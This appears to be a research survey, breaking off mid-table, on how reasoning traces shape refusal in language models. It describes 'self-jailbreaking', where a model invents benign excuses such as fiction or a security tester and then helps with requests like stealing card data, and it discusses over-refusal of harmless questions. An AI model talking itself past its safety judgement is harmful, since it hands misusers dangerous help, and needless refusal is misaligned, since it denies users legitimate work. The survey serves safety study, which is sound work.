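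Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one change of stance. Of these changes, 73% to 77% occurred when the outcome was already locked, and 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested in 87% to 98% of cases.

The models differ a good deal. The last column below gives the agreement between the three language models that labelled the stance of the sentences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

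| Model | Stance changes per trace | Significant changes per trace | Share significant | Agreement on stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.57 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% | 0.71 |

GPT-OSS-20B changes its stance least often, but its changes are the most likely to matter.

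Labelling errors may explain part of this pattern. If the labelling models mislabel a neutral sentence as leaning toward refusal, they record a change of stance that never happened, which should have no effect on the answers. The models with the most changes and the smallest share of significant ones are also those whose sentences the labelling models agreed on least. All three labelling models agreed on 64% of the sentences overall. Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think may also really waver more, in vaguer language that is harder to label.

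The percentages count changes, not traces, so a few traces that waver repeatedly have a lot of weight. Qwen3-8B averages 1.20 changes per trace, but at most 34% of its traces contain any, so those traces average at least 3.5 each. Once the outcome of such a trace is settled, every further change adds to the share of changes that have no effect. If no trace contained more than one significant change, 9% to 19% of all traces would contain one, compared with the 15% to 34% that waver at all. So a third or more of the wavering traces could include a change that affected the answer, even though most individual changes did not.

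A change with no statistically significant effect may still have had a small effect. With 100 answers at each cut, the refusal rate would have to move by about 13 points, for example from 30% to 43%, to be significant in a standard test. Several smaller shifts in the same direction could add up to a different outcome even if none was significant on its own. This matters less for the locked cases, where the answers were nearly unanimous to begin with.

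"Locked" here also means only that the outcome is settled if the model answers immediately after the cut. Even if all 100 immediate answers comply, the model might still refuse after another page of reasoning.

### Turning the reasoning off

Removing the reasoning is the most direct test of whether it is needed. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers with reasoning and 32 without for each of their harmful and benign prompts. They counted a prompt as refused in each condition if more than half of the answers were refusals. For example, a prompt refused 20 times without reasoning would keep its label if the model refused it 17 times with reasoning, but would change label if the model refused it only 15 times.

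Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept their label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. No model improved on both kinds of prompt with reasoning. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with reasoning, which meant fewer refusals of harmless requests but more harmful answers. GPT-OSS-20B changed in the opposite direction. Reasoning seems to have mostly changed how often the models complied overall, without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

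The top of the range, 30% of labels changed, is still large. In a pool of 2,500 prompts, reasoning would have reversed the usual outcome for 750. Ri and colleagues also tried softer measures that count any shift in the refusal rate, even if the label stays the same, and reached a similar conclusion, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception. They then made models reason past their natural stopping point by blocking the marker that ends the trace, which changed the refusal rates very little.

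A model trained to reason first may behave unusually when it has to answer with no trace, so the comparison could measure that disruption as well as the effect of reasoning. This concern applies least to models designed to answer with or without reasoning.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how models word their refusals, but it also compares the two modes in four such models, including two commercial ones. The researchers sent each model 200 harmful prompts and had another language model classify the responses. They counted a response as non-compliance if it didn't deliver what the user had asked for, even if it offered a safe alternative.

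| Model | Non-compliance without reasoning | Non-compliance with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The largest difference, 1.5 points, amounts to three prompts. Reasoning had more effect on how Qwen3-32B explained its refusals. The share with no stated reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and the share with an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. The other models did not show this pattern, and in GPT-5.3 refusals without a reason became more common.

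The study extends the comparison to commercial models, but the totals can stay similar even when responses to individual prompts change. If reasoning turned 20 refusals into compliance and 17 compliant responses into refusals, the number of refusals would fall by only three. Li and colleagues also collected only one response per prompt in each mode, so chance could produce differences of this size or cancel out a real one.

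By contrast, reasoning roughly tripled Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers in Yan and colleagues' tests on HEx-PHI. The two studies used different prompts and defined compliance differently. On Li and colleagues' prompts, Qwen3-32B already complied fully with 31% of requests without reasoning. The effect of reasoning may therefore depend heavily on the prompts, so a small total effect on one set doesn't show that reasoning has little effect in general.

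### How the two sets of restarts fit together

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causally influences refusal, while Ri and colleagues conclude that it largely rationalises an outcome that can be predicted beforehand. Both studies include Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The two conclusions are mostly about different comparisons.

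The probe at the first token can distinguish between prompts, but not between traces of one prompt that begin with the same word, because those traces share the same hidden state there. All five openings in the identity-theft example begin with "Okay", so any probe at that token must give them the same refusal score, although one leads to almost complete compliance and another to no compliance. At best, the probe can estimate how often the model refuses this prompt.

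Both findings can hold in the same model. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the model always refuses 45 and always answers 45, while the first sentence of its reasoning decides the other ten, which it refuses half the time. A probe that predicted each prompt's exact refusal rate would have an AUROC of 0.995 before any reasoning. Restarting the model from the bare prompt would give an average $4q(1-q)$ of only 0.1. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the outcome is fixed in advance, while someone who studied only the ten contested prompts might conclude that the reasoning determines it.

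Yamaguchi and colleagues' averages give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in scores is between runs of the same prompt. In the distilled Llama model, the standard deviation for a given prompt averages 0.212, so the variance averages at least $0.212^2$, or 0.045. The total variance of scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.621 is at most $0.621 \times 0.379$, or 0.235. At least 19% of the variation is therefore between answers to the same prompt. If the traces start with the same word, no reading at the first token could predict this part. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share is probably no more than about 13%, if nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1.

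The results of restarting after 20% of a trace are also compatible with the effect of the opening sentence, because a long trace is well past its first sentence by then. In both studies, the outcome is often settled early. They differ on whether the first few words still influence it, and on the contested prompts in the distilled Llama model, those words clearly do.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to reconcile. Its outcomes settled gradually in one study but varied little after 20% of the trace in the other. The choice of prompts could explain the difference. If a tenth of the prompts were still evenly split at that point and the rest were settled, the measure would average only about 0.09. But Ri and colleagues chose harder prompts, on which GPT-OSS-20B refuses less consistently, so the share of unsettled prompts may be larger in their study.

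The difference could also come from how each study restarted the model. Halfway through a trace, GPT-OSS-20B might refuse every time if it had to answer immediately, but reach either outcome if it could keep reasoning. Ri and colleagues, who made the model answer immediately, would then record the outcome as settled, while Yamaguchi and colleagues, who let it keep reasoning, would record it as open. Neither study used both methods on the same traces. In the stance results, GPT-OSS-20B's changes of stance were the most likely to affect the answer, which is consistent with its later reasoning having some influence.

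When every trace for a prompt leads to the same outcome, restarts alone can't show whether the reasoning was needed. As Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, a model could decide during the reasoning and still reach the same decision every time, much as a person who adds a column of figures five times gets the same total. The comparison with the reasoning turned off covers this case. The model usually reaches the same outcome without a trace if the prompt keeps its label, but a changed label means the reasoning made a difference, even if all the traces agree.

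## From refusal to compliance: reasoning that assumes benign intent

Most changes of stance in a reasoning trace don't change the answer. One that might occurs when the model recognises that a request is harmful but then assumes an innocent reason for it and goes on to help. Yong and Bach (2025) named this pattern in *Self-Jailbreaking*. In an ordinary jailbreak, a user tricks the model into getting past its safety training, but in self-jailbreaking the model introduces the excuse in its own trace, without any trick from the user.

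In one example, the request is for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The trace includes the idea that the request could come from a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request doesn't mention this. Other traces treat the request as hypothetical or as material for a story. Some include a possible benefit of helping, or speculation that the law makes an exception.

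### How often it happens

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three s1.1 models and two DeepSeek-R1 distillations. Each model answered the StrongREJECT requests after 500 tokens of thinking. GPT-5 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. This standard is strict because a 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

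GPT-5 also marked the self-jailbreaking sentences in each trace. To check its labels, Yong and Bach labelled 250 traces (nearly 8,300 sentences) by hand. GPT-5 had 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall in finding traces that contained such a sentence, and an F1 of 0.897 on individual sentences.

The original chat models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. After developers trained them on mathematics, science or code to make these reasoning models, they complied with 60% to 95%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. The rest did not, so self-jailbreaking leaves a large part of the rise unexplained, as Yong and Bach acknowledge.

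In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure is high partly because the instructions to GPT-5 define self-jailbreaking as rationalising a request that the model clearly understands to be harmful. In a separate test, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe when asked. But every prompt in that set is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

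The excuses don't seem to be copied from the training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training examples for common wordings such as "maybe the user", "fiction" and "hypothetical", and found none.

In reasoning traces with harmful content, sentences that consider the user's intent are much more common than sentences that excuse the request. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, used a language model to label 56,931 sentences from 1,018 such traces, written by four open reasoning models. A sentence is labelled *intent assessment* if it considers what the user wants without settling on an answer, and *intent rationalisation* if it settles on a benign motive in order to help. The first label was given to 7,849 sentences and the second to 780. Another 660 sentences recast the task itself as permissible, for instance as theoretical or educational.

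### One trace followed on two directions

To see what the excuses do inside a model, Yong and Bach measured two directions in its hidden states, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They took 100 questions from XSTest, the test for over-refusal, and prepended opposite instructions to them. For compliance, they told the model either always to help or always to decline. For perceived harmfulness, they asked the model to classify each question and told it to call everything either unsafe or safe. They kept only the responses that obeyed the instruction. For each layer $l$, the direction $v_l$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of responses.

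They took the directions from the Qwen chat model behind s1.1-7B, because it followed the instructions better, and applied them to s1.1-7B. The score at the last token of a sentence is

$$\text{projection}_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state and $V$ is a single long vector made by joining the directions of all the layers. The effect of a sentence is the projection after it minus the projection before it, averaged over the layers. If compliance averages 1.0 before a sentence and 1.5 after it, the sentence has an effect of +0.5.

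Their main example is a request for help in creating a website that promotes white supremacy. The trace from s1.1-7B has 26 sentences, numbered from 0:

| Sentence | What the trace does |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Takes up the task as its own and begins to plan it |
| 5 | Notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places |
| 6 | Proposes a mock website for educational purposes |
| 9 | Supposes that the user is curious or writing a story |
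| 10–14 | Turns cautious again and mentions the duties of a responsible assistant |
| 15–16 | Supposes a student of extremism, then a satirical site |
| 20 | Plans to give general information with a warning |
| 22 | Limits the site to education, satire or parody |
| 23–25 | Begins an outline |

The answer calls such a site illegal and unethical, then gives a step-by-step guide "for educational purposes or satire".

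Compliance rises at the sentences that contain excuses, most clearly between sentences 9 and 15, well before the end-of-thinking tokens, where Yin and colleagues found the refusal cliff. The harmfulness curve is harder to interpret. Yong and Bach write that its values decrease by becoming less negative, but becoming less negative is an increase. They also treat negative values as a sign of recognised harm in one place and of perceived safety in another.

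The level of perceived harmfulness also depends on which tokens are used to build the direction. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the StrongREJECT requests have negative projections, as if they were safe, when the direction comes from response tokens, but strongly positive ones when it comes from prompt tokens. Perceived harmfulness drops at sentences 6 and 22 with both directions, so changes are more reliable here than levels.

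The version from response tokens may partly detect the word "unsafe", which the model had been told to write, much as Yin and colleagues' probe may have detected an upcoming apology.

### Replacing the excuse with another sentence

A single trace can't show whether the excuse itself causes these changes. Yong and Bach therefore replaced it in 102 hand-labelled cases. Whenever GPT-5 marked a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they went back to the start of that sentence and sampled it again until GPT-5 no longer marked it. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. The changes were:

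| | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking sentence | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The self-jailbreaking sentences raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness, while the regenerated ones left both about where they were. The same happened with each form of excuse:

| Excuse | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
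|---|---|---|
| Benign user | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Educational purpose | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Hypothetical situation | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Fiction | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Good outcome | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Legal exception | +2.6 | −1.9 |

Perceived harmfulness falls most when the reasoning includes an assumption that the user is benign, and least when it includes a search for a legal exception. That makes sense, because a legal exception can make an act permissible without making it less harmful. The differences in compliance between types of reasoning are mostly within the margins of error.

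The comparison is good evidence that the excuse changes the hidden states, but it doesn't show how much the excuse changes the answer, because Yong and Bach give no refusal rates for the two versions of each trace. Wording could also account for part of the difference in hidden states. "Maybe the user is a student" is more innocent than a sentence about hate crimes, so the hidden state at its last token could look less harmful even if the model was going to comply in either case.

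### Restoring the perception of harm

Yong and Bach also changed s1.1-7B's hidden states directly. Right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, they began adding the perceived-harmfulness direction in every layer and let the model continue. Without this steering, about 90% of the answers were rated 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details. Stronger steering made the model refuse more often. Subtracting the compliance direction at the same point also increased refusals.

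To undo the effect of the excuse, they also set the strength separately for each layer, in proportion to how far the projection had fallen there. In the example of the white supremacist website, the trace then changed to include the possibility that the user was planning something illegal, and the answer was a refusal.

The compliance and harmfulness directions have different effects, as the refusal and harmfulness directions did in Zhao and colleagues' chat models. The cosine similarity between compliance and harmfulness is only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yong and Bach gave the model a harmful request and asked it to classify whether the request could cause harm. The model declined when they subtracted the compliance direction, but called the request safe when they subtracted the harmfulness direction.

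The steering results show that a stronger perception of harm can make the model refuse even after the excuse, but they don't establish that the excuse caused it to comply. Strong enough steering towards perceiving harm might make the model refuse after any sentence, or refuse a harmless request, and Yong and Bach report no control for either possibility in this experiment.

### Warnings instead of excuses

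In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a broader pattern. They sampled 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing how to respond. A case counts as self-jailbreak if the model notices the risk and later overrides that judgement. These cases made up nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In the remaining unsafe answers, the model never noticed the risk.

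Across five models, 57% to 59% of the self-jailbreak cases were warnings, in which the model assumed that a disclaimer would make a harmful answer acceptable, rather than making an excuse for the user. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the request as benign, and in 2% to 5% it was confused by contradictory conditions in the prompt.

This helps explain why the second study's figure is so much higher than the first's. In DeepSeek-R1, benign reinterpretation accounts for 40.9% of the self-jailbreak cases, or about 38% of all unsafe answers. That is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%.

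The prompts also differ. The disguise in a WildJailbreak request is often a story about a novelist or a researcher, and a model that accepts it has been persuaded at least partly by the user. Under the narrower definition, which excludes any deception by the user, some of these cases would count as ordinary jailbreaks.

Mao and colleagues also trained models on corrected traces. One method, Safety Recomposition, keeps the part of the trace that notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and the plan that follow. The other, Safety Backtrack, leaves the trace unchanged and adds a self-check at the end. In the second method, the model learns to write only the self-check and the answer, with the flawed reasoning as context. For Qwen3-32B, the averages over five sets of harmful requests and four reasoning tests were:

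| Training | Attack success rate | Accuracy in reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |

Both methods lower the attack success rate about as much as SafeKey or more, and they reduce reasoning performance much less. A further test on Qwen3-8B suggests that training on the flawed reasoning does some harm. When Mao and colleagues trained the model to write both the original reasoning and the self-check, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.4%, compared with 8.0% when they trained it to write only the self-check.

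### Whether there is a refusal to reverse

In s1.1-7B, the excuse may only justify a leaning toward compliance that was there from the start. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, its compliance projection on the StrongREJECT requests is strongly positive. In the Qwen chat model it was made from, the projection at the same token is strongly negative. The term "self-jailbreaking" suggests that the model would have refused without the excuse, which is doubtful for s1.1-7B.

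The order of events in the example fits this interpretation. The trace starts planning the website in sentences 2 to 4, before it mentions any legal problem. Kakkar and colleagues found such direct starts in 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, meaning that the five sentences before that content contained no excuse and no mention of risk or rules. They count the first step of a harmful plan as harmful content, so they would probably classify the website trace as a direct start, even though it contains many excuses later.

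The three Qwen3 models that Mao and colleagues tested gave 74% to 91% as many harmful answers with thinking off as with thinking on. If most harmful answers depended on an excuse in the reasoning, turning the reasoning off should have prevented most of them. The two settings may have produced harmful answers to different prompts, since a model that doesn't reason first can make other mistakes. But it would be a coincidence if those mistakes almost exactly replaced the ones that excuses had caused.

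Models can also lean towards an answer before they justify it when they answer multiple-choice questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, planted hints that favoured one of the options. Models often switched to the hinted option and wrote a chain of thought that justified it without mentioning the hint. A probe run before any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

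But the excuse moved the hidden states and the regenerated sentences that replaced it did not, which is hard to explain if the excuse only justifies an existing leaning to comply. Yong and Bach also added self-jailbreaking sentences from s1.1-7B to the prompts of other models. With these sentences added, the original Qwen chat model, which normally refuses over 95% of these requests, gave harmful answers, as did models from other families. Those models had no existing leaning to comply for the sentences to justify. In this test, however, the excuse was part of the user's message, so it worked like an ordinary jailbreak.

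The two accounts can be combined. A model may start out leaning towards compliance, lean less that way when the trace mentions the harm, and return to it because of the excuse. Suppose that s1.1-7B would comply in 80 of 100 restarts from the bare prompt, close to its actual attack success rate of 80.2%, in 45 after the sentence about illegality, and in 90 after the excuse. The excuse would then reverse a real move towards refusal, even though the model leaned towards compliance at the start. The published measurements fit this pattern, but they also fit one in which all three figures are 80 and the excuse has no effect.

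Restarts could settle the question, but they would have to begin before the trace first mentions the harm, just after that mention, and after the excuse or its replacement. Chan and colleagues, including Yong and Bach, had already made s1.1-7B answer after every sentence of its reasoning, but they used the answers to train probes and did not compare sentences with and without an excuse.

Assuming benign intent doesn't always lead to compliance. Kakkar and colleagues describe a response by Gemma-2-9B, a chat model, to a request for a guide to trapping wild birds. The response starts with the assumption that the user is interested "for educational purposes", but then declines and explains that trapping can injure the animals. How often this happens is unknown, because their main dataset includes only traces already labelled as harmful.

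### The same reasoning on borderline requests

Assuming benign intent is often right. Someone who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program, and a model that refuses has misread the question. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives an example in which a safety-tuned model apologises and says it can't help with killing a Python process.

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same question about killing a Python process to test whether reflection helps. They trained Llama-2-7B on a small set of instructions that included 200 harmful requests with refusals, and varied how many of these refusals came with an explanation of the request. With no explanations, the model refused to answer, calling the question illegal or harmful. With explanations for half of the refusals, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting it.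 With explanations for all of them, it first described the question as a programming matter and then answered it.

They also tested five finished chat models with prompts alone. One prompt asked for a direct answer, and the other asked the model to explain the request step by step before answering. These are the shares of XSTest requests that the models complied with:

| Model | Harmless, direct | Harmless, explained first | Harmful, direct | Harmful, explained first |
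|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B | 48% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma-1-7B | 52% | 68% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 94% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 94% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 93% | 2% | 1% |

Explaining first made the five chat models more willing to answer the harmless questions and hardly changed their response to the harmful ones. By contrast, reasoning increased compliance with both kinds of request in most of the reasoning models that Ri and colleagues tested. The chat models had not had the kind of reasoning training that made s1.1-7B so compliant, so they may have been more inclined to refuse when they began explaining. The harmful requests in XSTest are also fairly blunt, which makes them easier to distinguish from the harmless ones.

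The two directions can't distinguish a benign interpretation that corrects a mistake from one that introduces a mistake. If a model begins its reasoning about the Python question with the word "kill" and then works out that it means stopping a program, perceived harmfulness should fall and compliance should rise, just as they do after an excuse. Yong and Bach built both directions from questions of this type.

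The meaning of "process" in programming is a fact that the model can use to resolve an ambiguity in the question, whereas "Maybe the user is testing the shop's defences" adds no information about who sent the request. If one in ten people who ask how to steal card details were security testers, adding that sentence to the trace would not change the proportion, and the other nine would get the same instructions.

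Many requests are less clear than either of these. The user in the lockout example mentioned a trapped cat, which may or may not be real. Training a model never to assume a benign motive would make it refuse more of these unclear requests, including honest ones. All five safety tests in the second self-jailbreak study use only harmful requests, so the study does not show whether its training methods have this side effect.

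### Fifty safety examples

A small amount of safety training removed nearly all of a model's harmful answers but not the excuses in its reasoning. Yong and Bach took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of traces that name the safety policy that applies to a request and reason from it. They added these to the 1,000 training examples of s1.1-7B and retrained it from the Qwen chat model. The new model refused over 95% of the StrongREJECT requests. Its attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and its mathematics and science scores did not fall. The attack success rate of a Llama model trained the same way fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

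About 37% of the traces that ended in a safe answer still contained self-jailbreaking, and 20% to 60% of the harmful answers in the original nine models followed a trace that contained it. These figures come from different models, so we can't use them to measure how much self-jailbreaking affects the answer, but they show that its presence alone is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be harmful.

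Yong and Bach attribute the result to the retrained model's lower compliance projection at the last prompt token. It is well below that of s1.1-7B, so an excuse that would previously have been enough for the model to comply may no longer be. The protection is weaker when the user disguises the request. On WildJailbreak, the retrained model still complied with 19.7% of requests, down from 90.7%.

The meaning of the 37% also depends on what counts as self-jailbreaking. In Yong and Bach's example, the user asks for a computer virus. The model looks for a way to offer some information safely and considers that the user may be curious or studying, but concludes that "it's better to refuse" even then. This differs from a trace in which the model accepts the excuse and plans to help. If many of the 37% are like this example, the training changed how the model handles an excuse in its reasoning,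 as well as how strongly it leans towards compliance before the reasoning starts.

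## From compliance to refusal: safety reflection late in the reasoning

A reasoning trace can also start by planning a harmful answer, then turn to whether the request is safe, and end in a refusal or a harmless alternative. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a trace from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation. The request is for a social media campaign that promotes unprotected group sex. The trace begins with the target audience and an empowering tone, then mentions infections and raises the possibility that the campaign should educate people instead. The next paragraph returns to the original request and suggests that the user may want to challenge social norms. The trace then gives priority to the risks, and the plan becomes a campaign for protection and abstinence.

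The guess about social norms is the kind of excuse found in self-jailbreaking, but this time it doesn't lead to a harmful answer.

### Questions before the turn

Kim and colleagues looked for what sets off such turns. They gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and kept 87 usable responses. The safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 judged 49 of the final answers safe and 38 unsafe. GPT-4.1 then labelled every paragraph of the traces:

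- *question* if it asks whether the content might be unsafe or against policy
- *harmful* if it explores, evaluates or provides what the request is after
- *safe* if it refuses or changes the content to avoid harm
- *neutral* if it only describes or organises

| Label | Paragraphs in traces with safe answers | Paragraphs in traces with unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 69 (15%) | 23 (4%) |
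| Safe | 100 (22%) | 28 (5%) |
| Harmful | 177 (39%) | 421 (80%) |
| Neutral | 110 (24%) | 51 (10%) |

Questions were the rarest kind of paragraph but the most likely to lead directly to a safe one. Kim and colleagues call them a "cognitive brake". The 38 traces with unsafe answers still contained 23 questions, about three for every five traces, so many questions evidently didn't prevent an unsafe answer. Kim and colleagues' description of questions as nearly absent from these traces is therefore too strong.

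Traces with safe answers still contain an average of 3.6 paragraphs labeled harmful. This suggests that models often start on a harmful plan and then drop it. But the label also covers paragraphs that only evaluate a harmful plan, and the published totals don't show whether the harmful paragraphs came before the safe ones.

The pattern also doesn't show that the question causes the turn to refusal. A model may be more likely to write a question when it is already moving toward refusal. Suppose it raises a question in 40 of 100 traces and refuses in 32 of those, but refuses in only 12 of the other 60. Adding a question to the 60 wouldn't necessarily raise their refusal rate to 80%, because they may differ from the 40 in other ways. Yong and Bach avoided this problem in their study of excuses by replacing the excuse and keeping everything before it the same. Kim and colleagues did not do this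 for questions.

### Entropy as a sign of a locked decision

Kim and colleagues also wanted to know when a question is most useful. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token just before each paragraph, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, $H$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 90%, $H$ falls to about 0.33.

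Average entropy was 1.296 before questions, 1.451 before harmful paragraphs, 1.482 before safe ones and 1.549 before neutral ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that questions arise when the model has committed to a course, and they call these moments "decision-locking points".

The difference is small. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.296 corresponds to a choice among 3.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 4.4 for the average of the other three kinds. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.032$), but paragraphs from the same trace are not independent, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

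Another, simpler explanation is that many questions start with a stock phrase such as "Wait", and the next token is fairly predictable when a model is about to write one. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, whereas an outcome counts as locked in the restart experiments when nearly all restarts end the same way. The next token can therefore be predictable while it is still uncertain whether the model will refuse. Kim and colleagues did not restart the model at low-entropy points to test whether outcomes there were more settled than elsewhere.

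### How often late reversals happen

No study discussed here reports in how many traces the model plans a harmful answer, then changes course late in its reasoning without outside help and refuses. A few figures give a rough idea.

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-Guard to judge the reasoning and the answer separately for seven DeepSeek-R1 models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation to the full model. On StrongREJECT, 57.2% of the responses had unsafe reasoning, and about 39% of these still ended in a safe answer. On WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests, only 18% of the responses with unsafe reasoning ended in a safe answer. Some of these cases will be reversals from compliance to refusal. Others may be traces that included harmful details but leaned towards refusal throughout, or answers that left those details out.

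In Ri and colleagues' study, at most 9% to 19% of traces, depending on the model, contained a stance change that measurably affected the answer. This includes changes in both directions, so turns toward refusal that affected the answer can't have been more common than that in these traces.

When safety reflection occurs, it often comes early. In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a "safety aha moment" in the first sentence after the trace restates the request. A sentence such as "Hmm, this is concerning" tends to lead to a safe answer, while starting work on the task tends to lead to a harmful one. They checked 30 responses by hand from each of two models, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation and a version trained on STAR-1. The sentence after the restatement indicated whether the answer would be safe in 26 of the 30 responses from the first model and all 30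 from the second. This fits the finding that the opening sentence can decide the outcome in the same distilled model. Zhou and colleagues also found traces in which the first model mentioned safety at the start but still answered the request, though they don't count them.

In mathematics, too, reflection mostly confirms the first answer, as *First Try Matters* (2025) found with eight reasoning models on five sets of problems. Better accuracy came mainly from getting the first answer right.

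### Forcing the model to think longer

If late reflection makes answers safer, giving the model more time to reflect should help. Jiang and colleagues tested this in February 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1. They compared the models' default behaviour with three alternatives. One forced the trace to be empty. Another forced it to consist of a single sentence announcing that the model could answer without much thought. The third replaced the marker that ends the trace and could add a word such as "Wait", until it had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. These are the percentages of responses that Llama-Guard judged safe:

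| Size of R1 distillation | StrongREJECT, default | No thinking | One sentence | Longer thinking | WildJailbreak, default | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 61.2 |
| 7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| 8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| 14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| 32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
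| 70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

The models were safer with no thinking or longer thinking than with the default. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct, and that skipping the trace helps because no unsafe reasoning can lead them away from it. They guess that a longer trace helps because it lets the model reflect on its earlier reasoning.

Part of the advantage of no thinking probably comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answer together, so a refusal after some harmful planning could count as unsafe. With the default setting, the seven models' scores on StrongREJECT averaged about 48%, but 63.5% of the answers were safe when judged alone. An empty trace removes this penalty, but the penalty doesn't explain the whole difference, since 63.5% is still far below the 99.7% without thinking.

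The paper's example of longer thinking is also ambiguous. Asked for napalm recipes, the 8-billion-parameter model starts to consider household ingredients, then decides not to provide any recipe. The rest of the trace repeats this decision about ten times. The model first switches to refusing in the middle of a list of ingredients, which would be an odd place to end its reasoning. It may therefore have switched without being forced to think longer, and the forced thinking may have added only the repetitions.

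Later work gives the guess little general support. Ri and colleagues found that forcing models to reason longer hardly changed their refusal rates, though they did not add a "Wait" to invite the model to reconsider. Their prompts also matter, because most of the harmful requests came from WildJailbreak, where the gains in the table are also small for most models. The 7B model's gain of 2.4 points there is six prompts out of 250. Longer thinking seems to help mainly with blunt requests, where the harm is easy to notice on a second look.

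By contrast, *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) cites a study by Zaremba and colleagues in which more computation during reasoning often made attacks on OpenAI's o1 models less successful. The effect of longer reasoning may therefore depend on what a model has learned to do with the extra text.

### Inserting a reminder

SafeRemind, the method that Kim and colleagues built on their findings, inserts a reminder into the trace instead of relying on the model to generate a question. At the end of each paragraph in the trace, SafeRemind calculates the entropy of the next token. If the entropy is below 0.5, it adds the reminder and the model continues. By default, it adds at most one reminder per trace.

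In the 7-billion-parameter distillation, SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 53% to 90%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell only from 88.4% to 86.2%, but refusals of the harmless questions in XSTest rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. The model avoided, for example, a question about what kind of drug crack is. Kim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, including the word "illegal", so some of the refusals they counted may have been answers that mentioned the law.

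The timing seems to matter less than the theory of locked decisions implies. Kim and colleagues also tried inserting the reminder when the entropy was *above* a threshold:

| When the reminder is inserted | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% |
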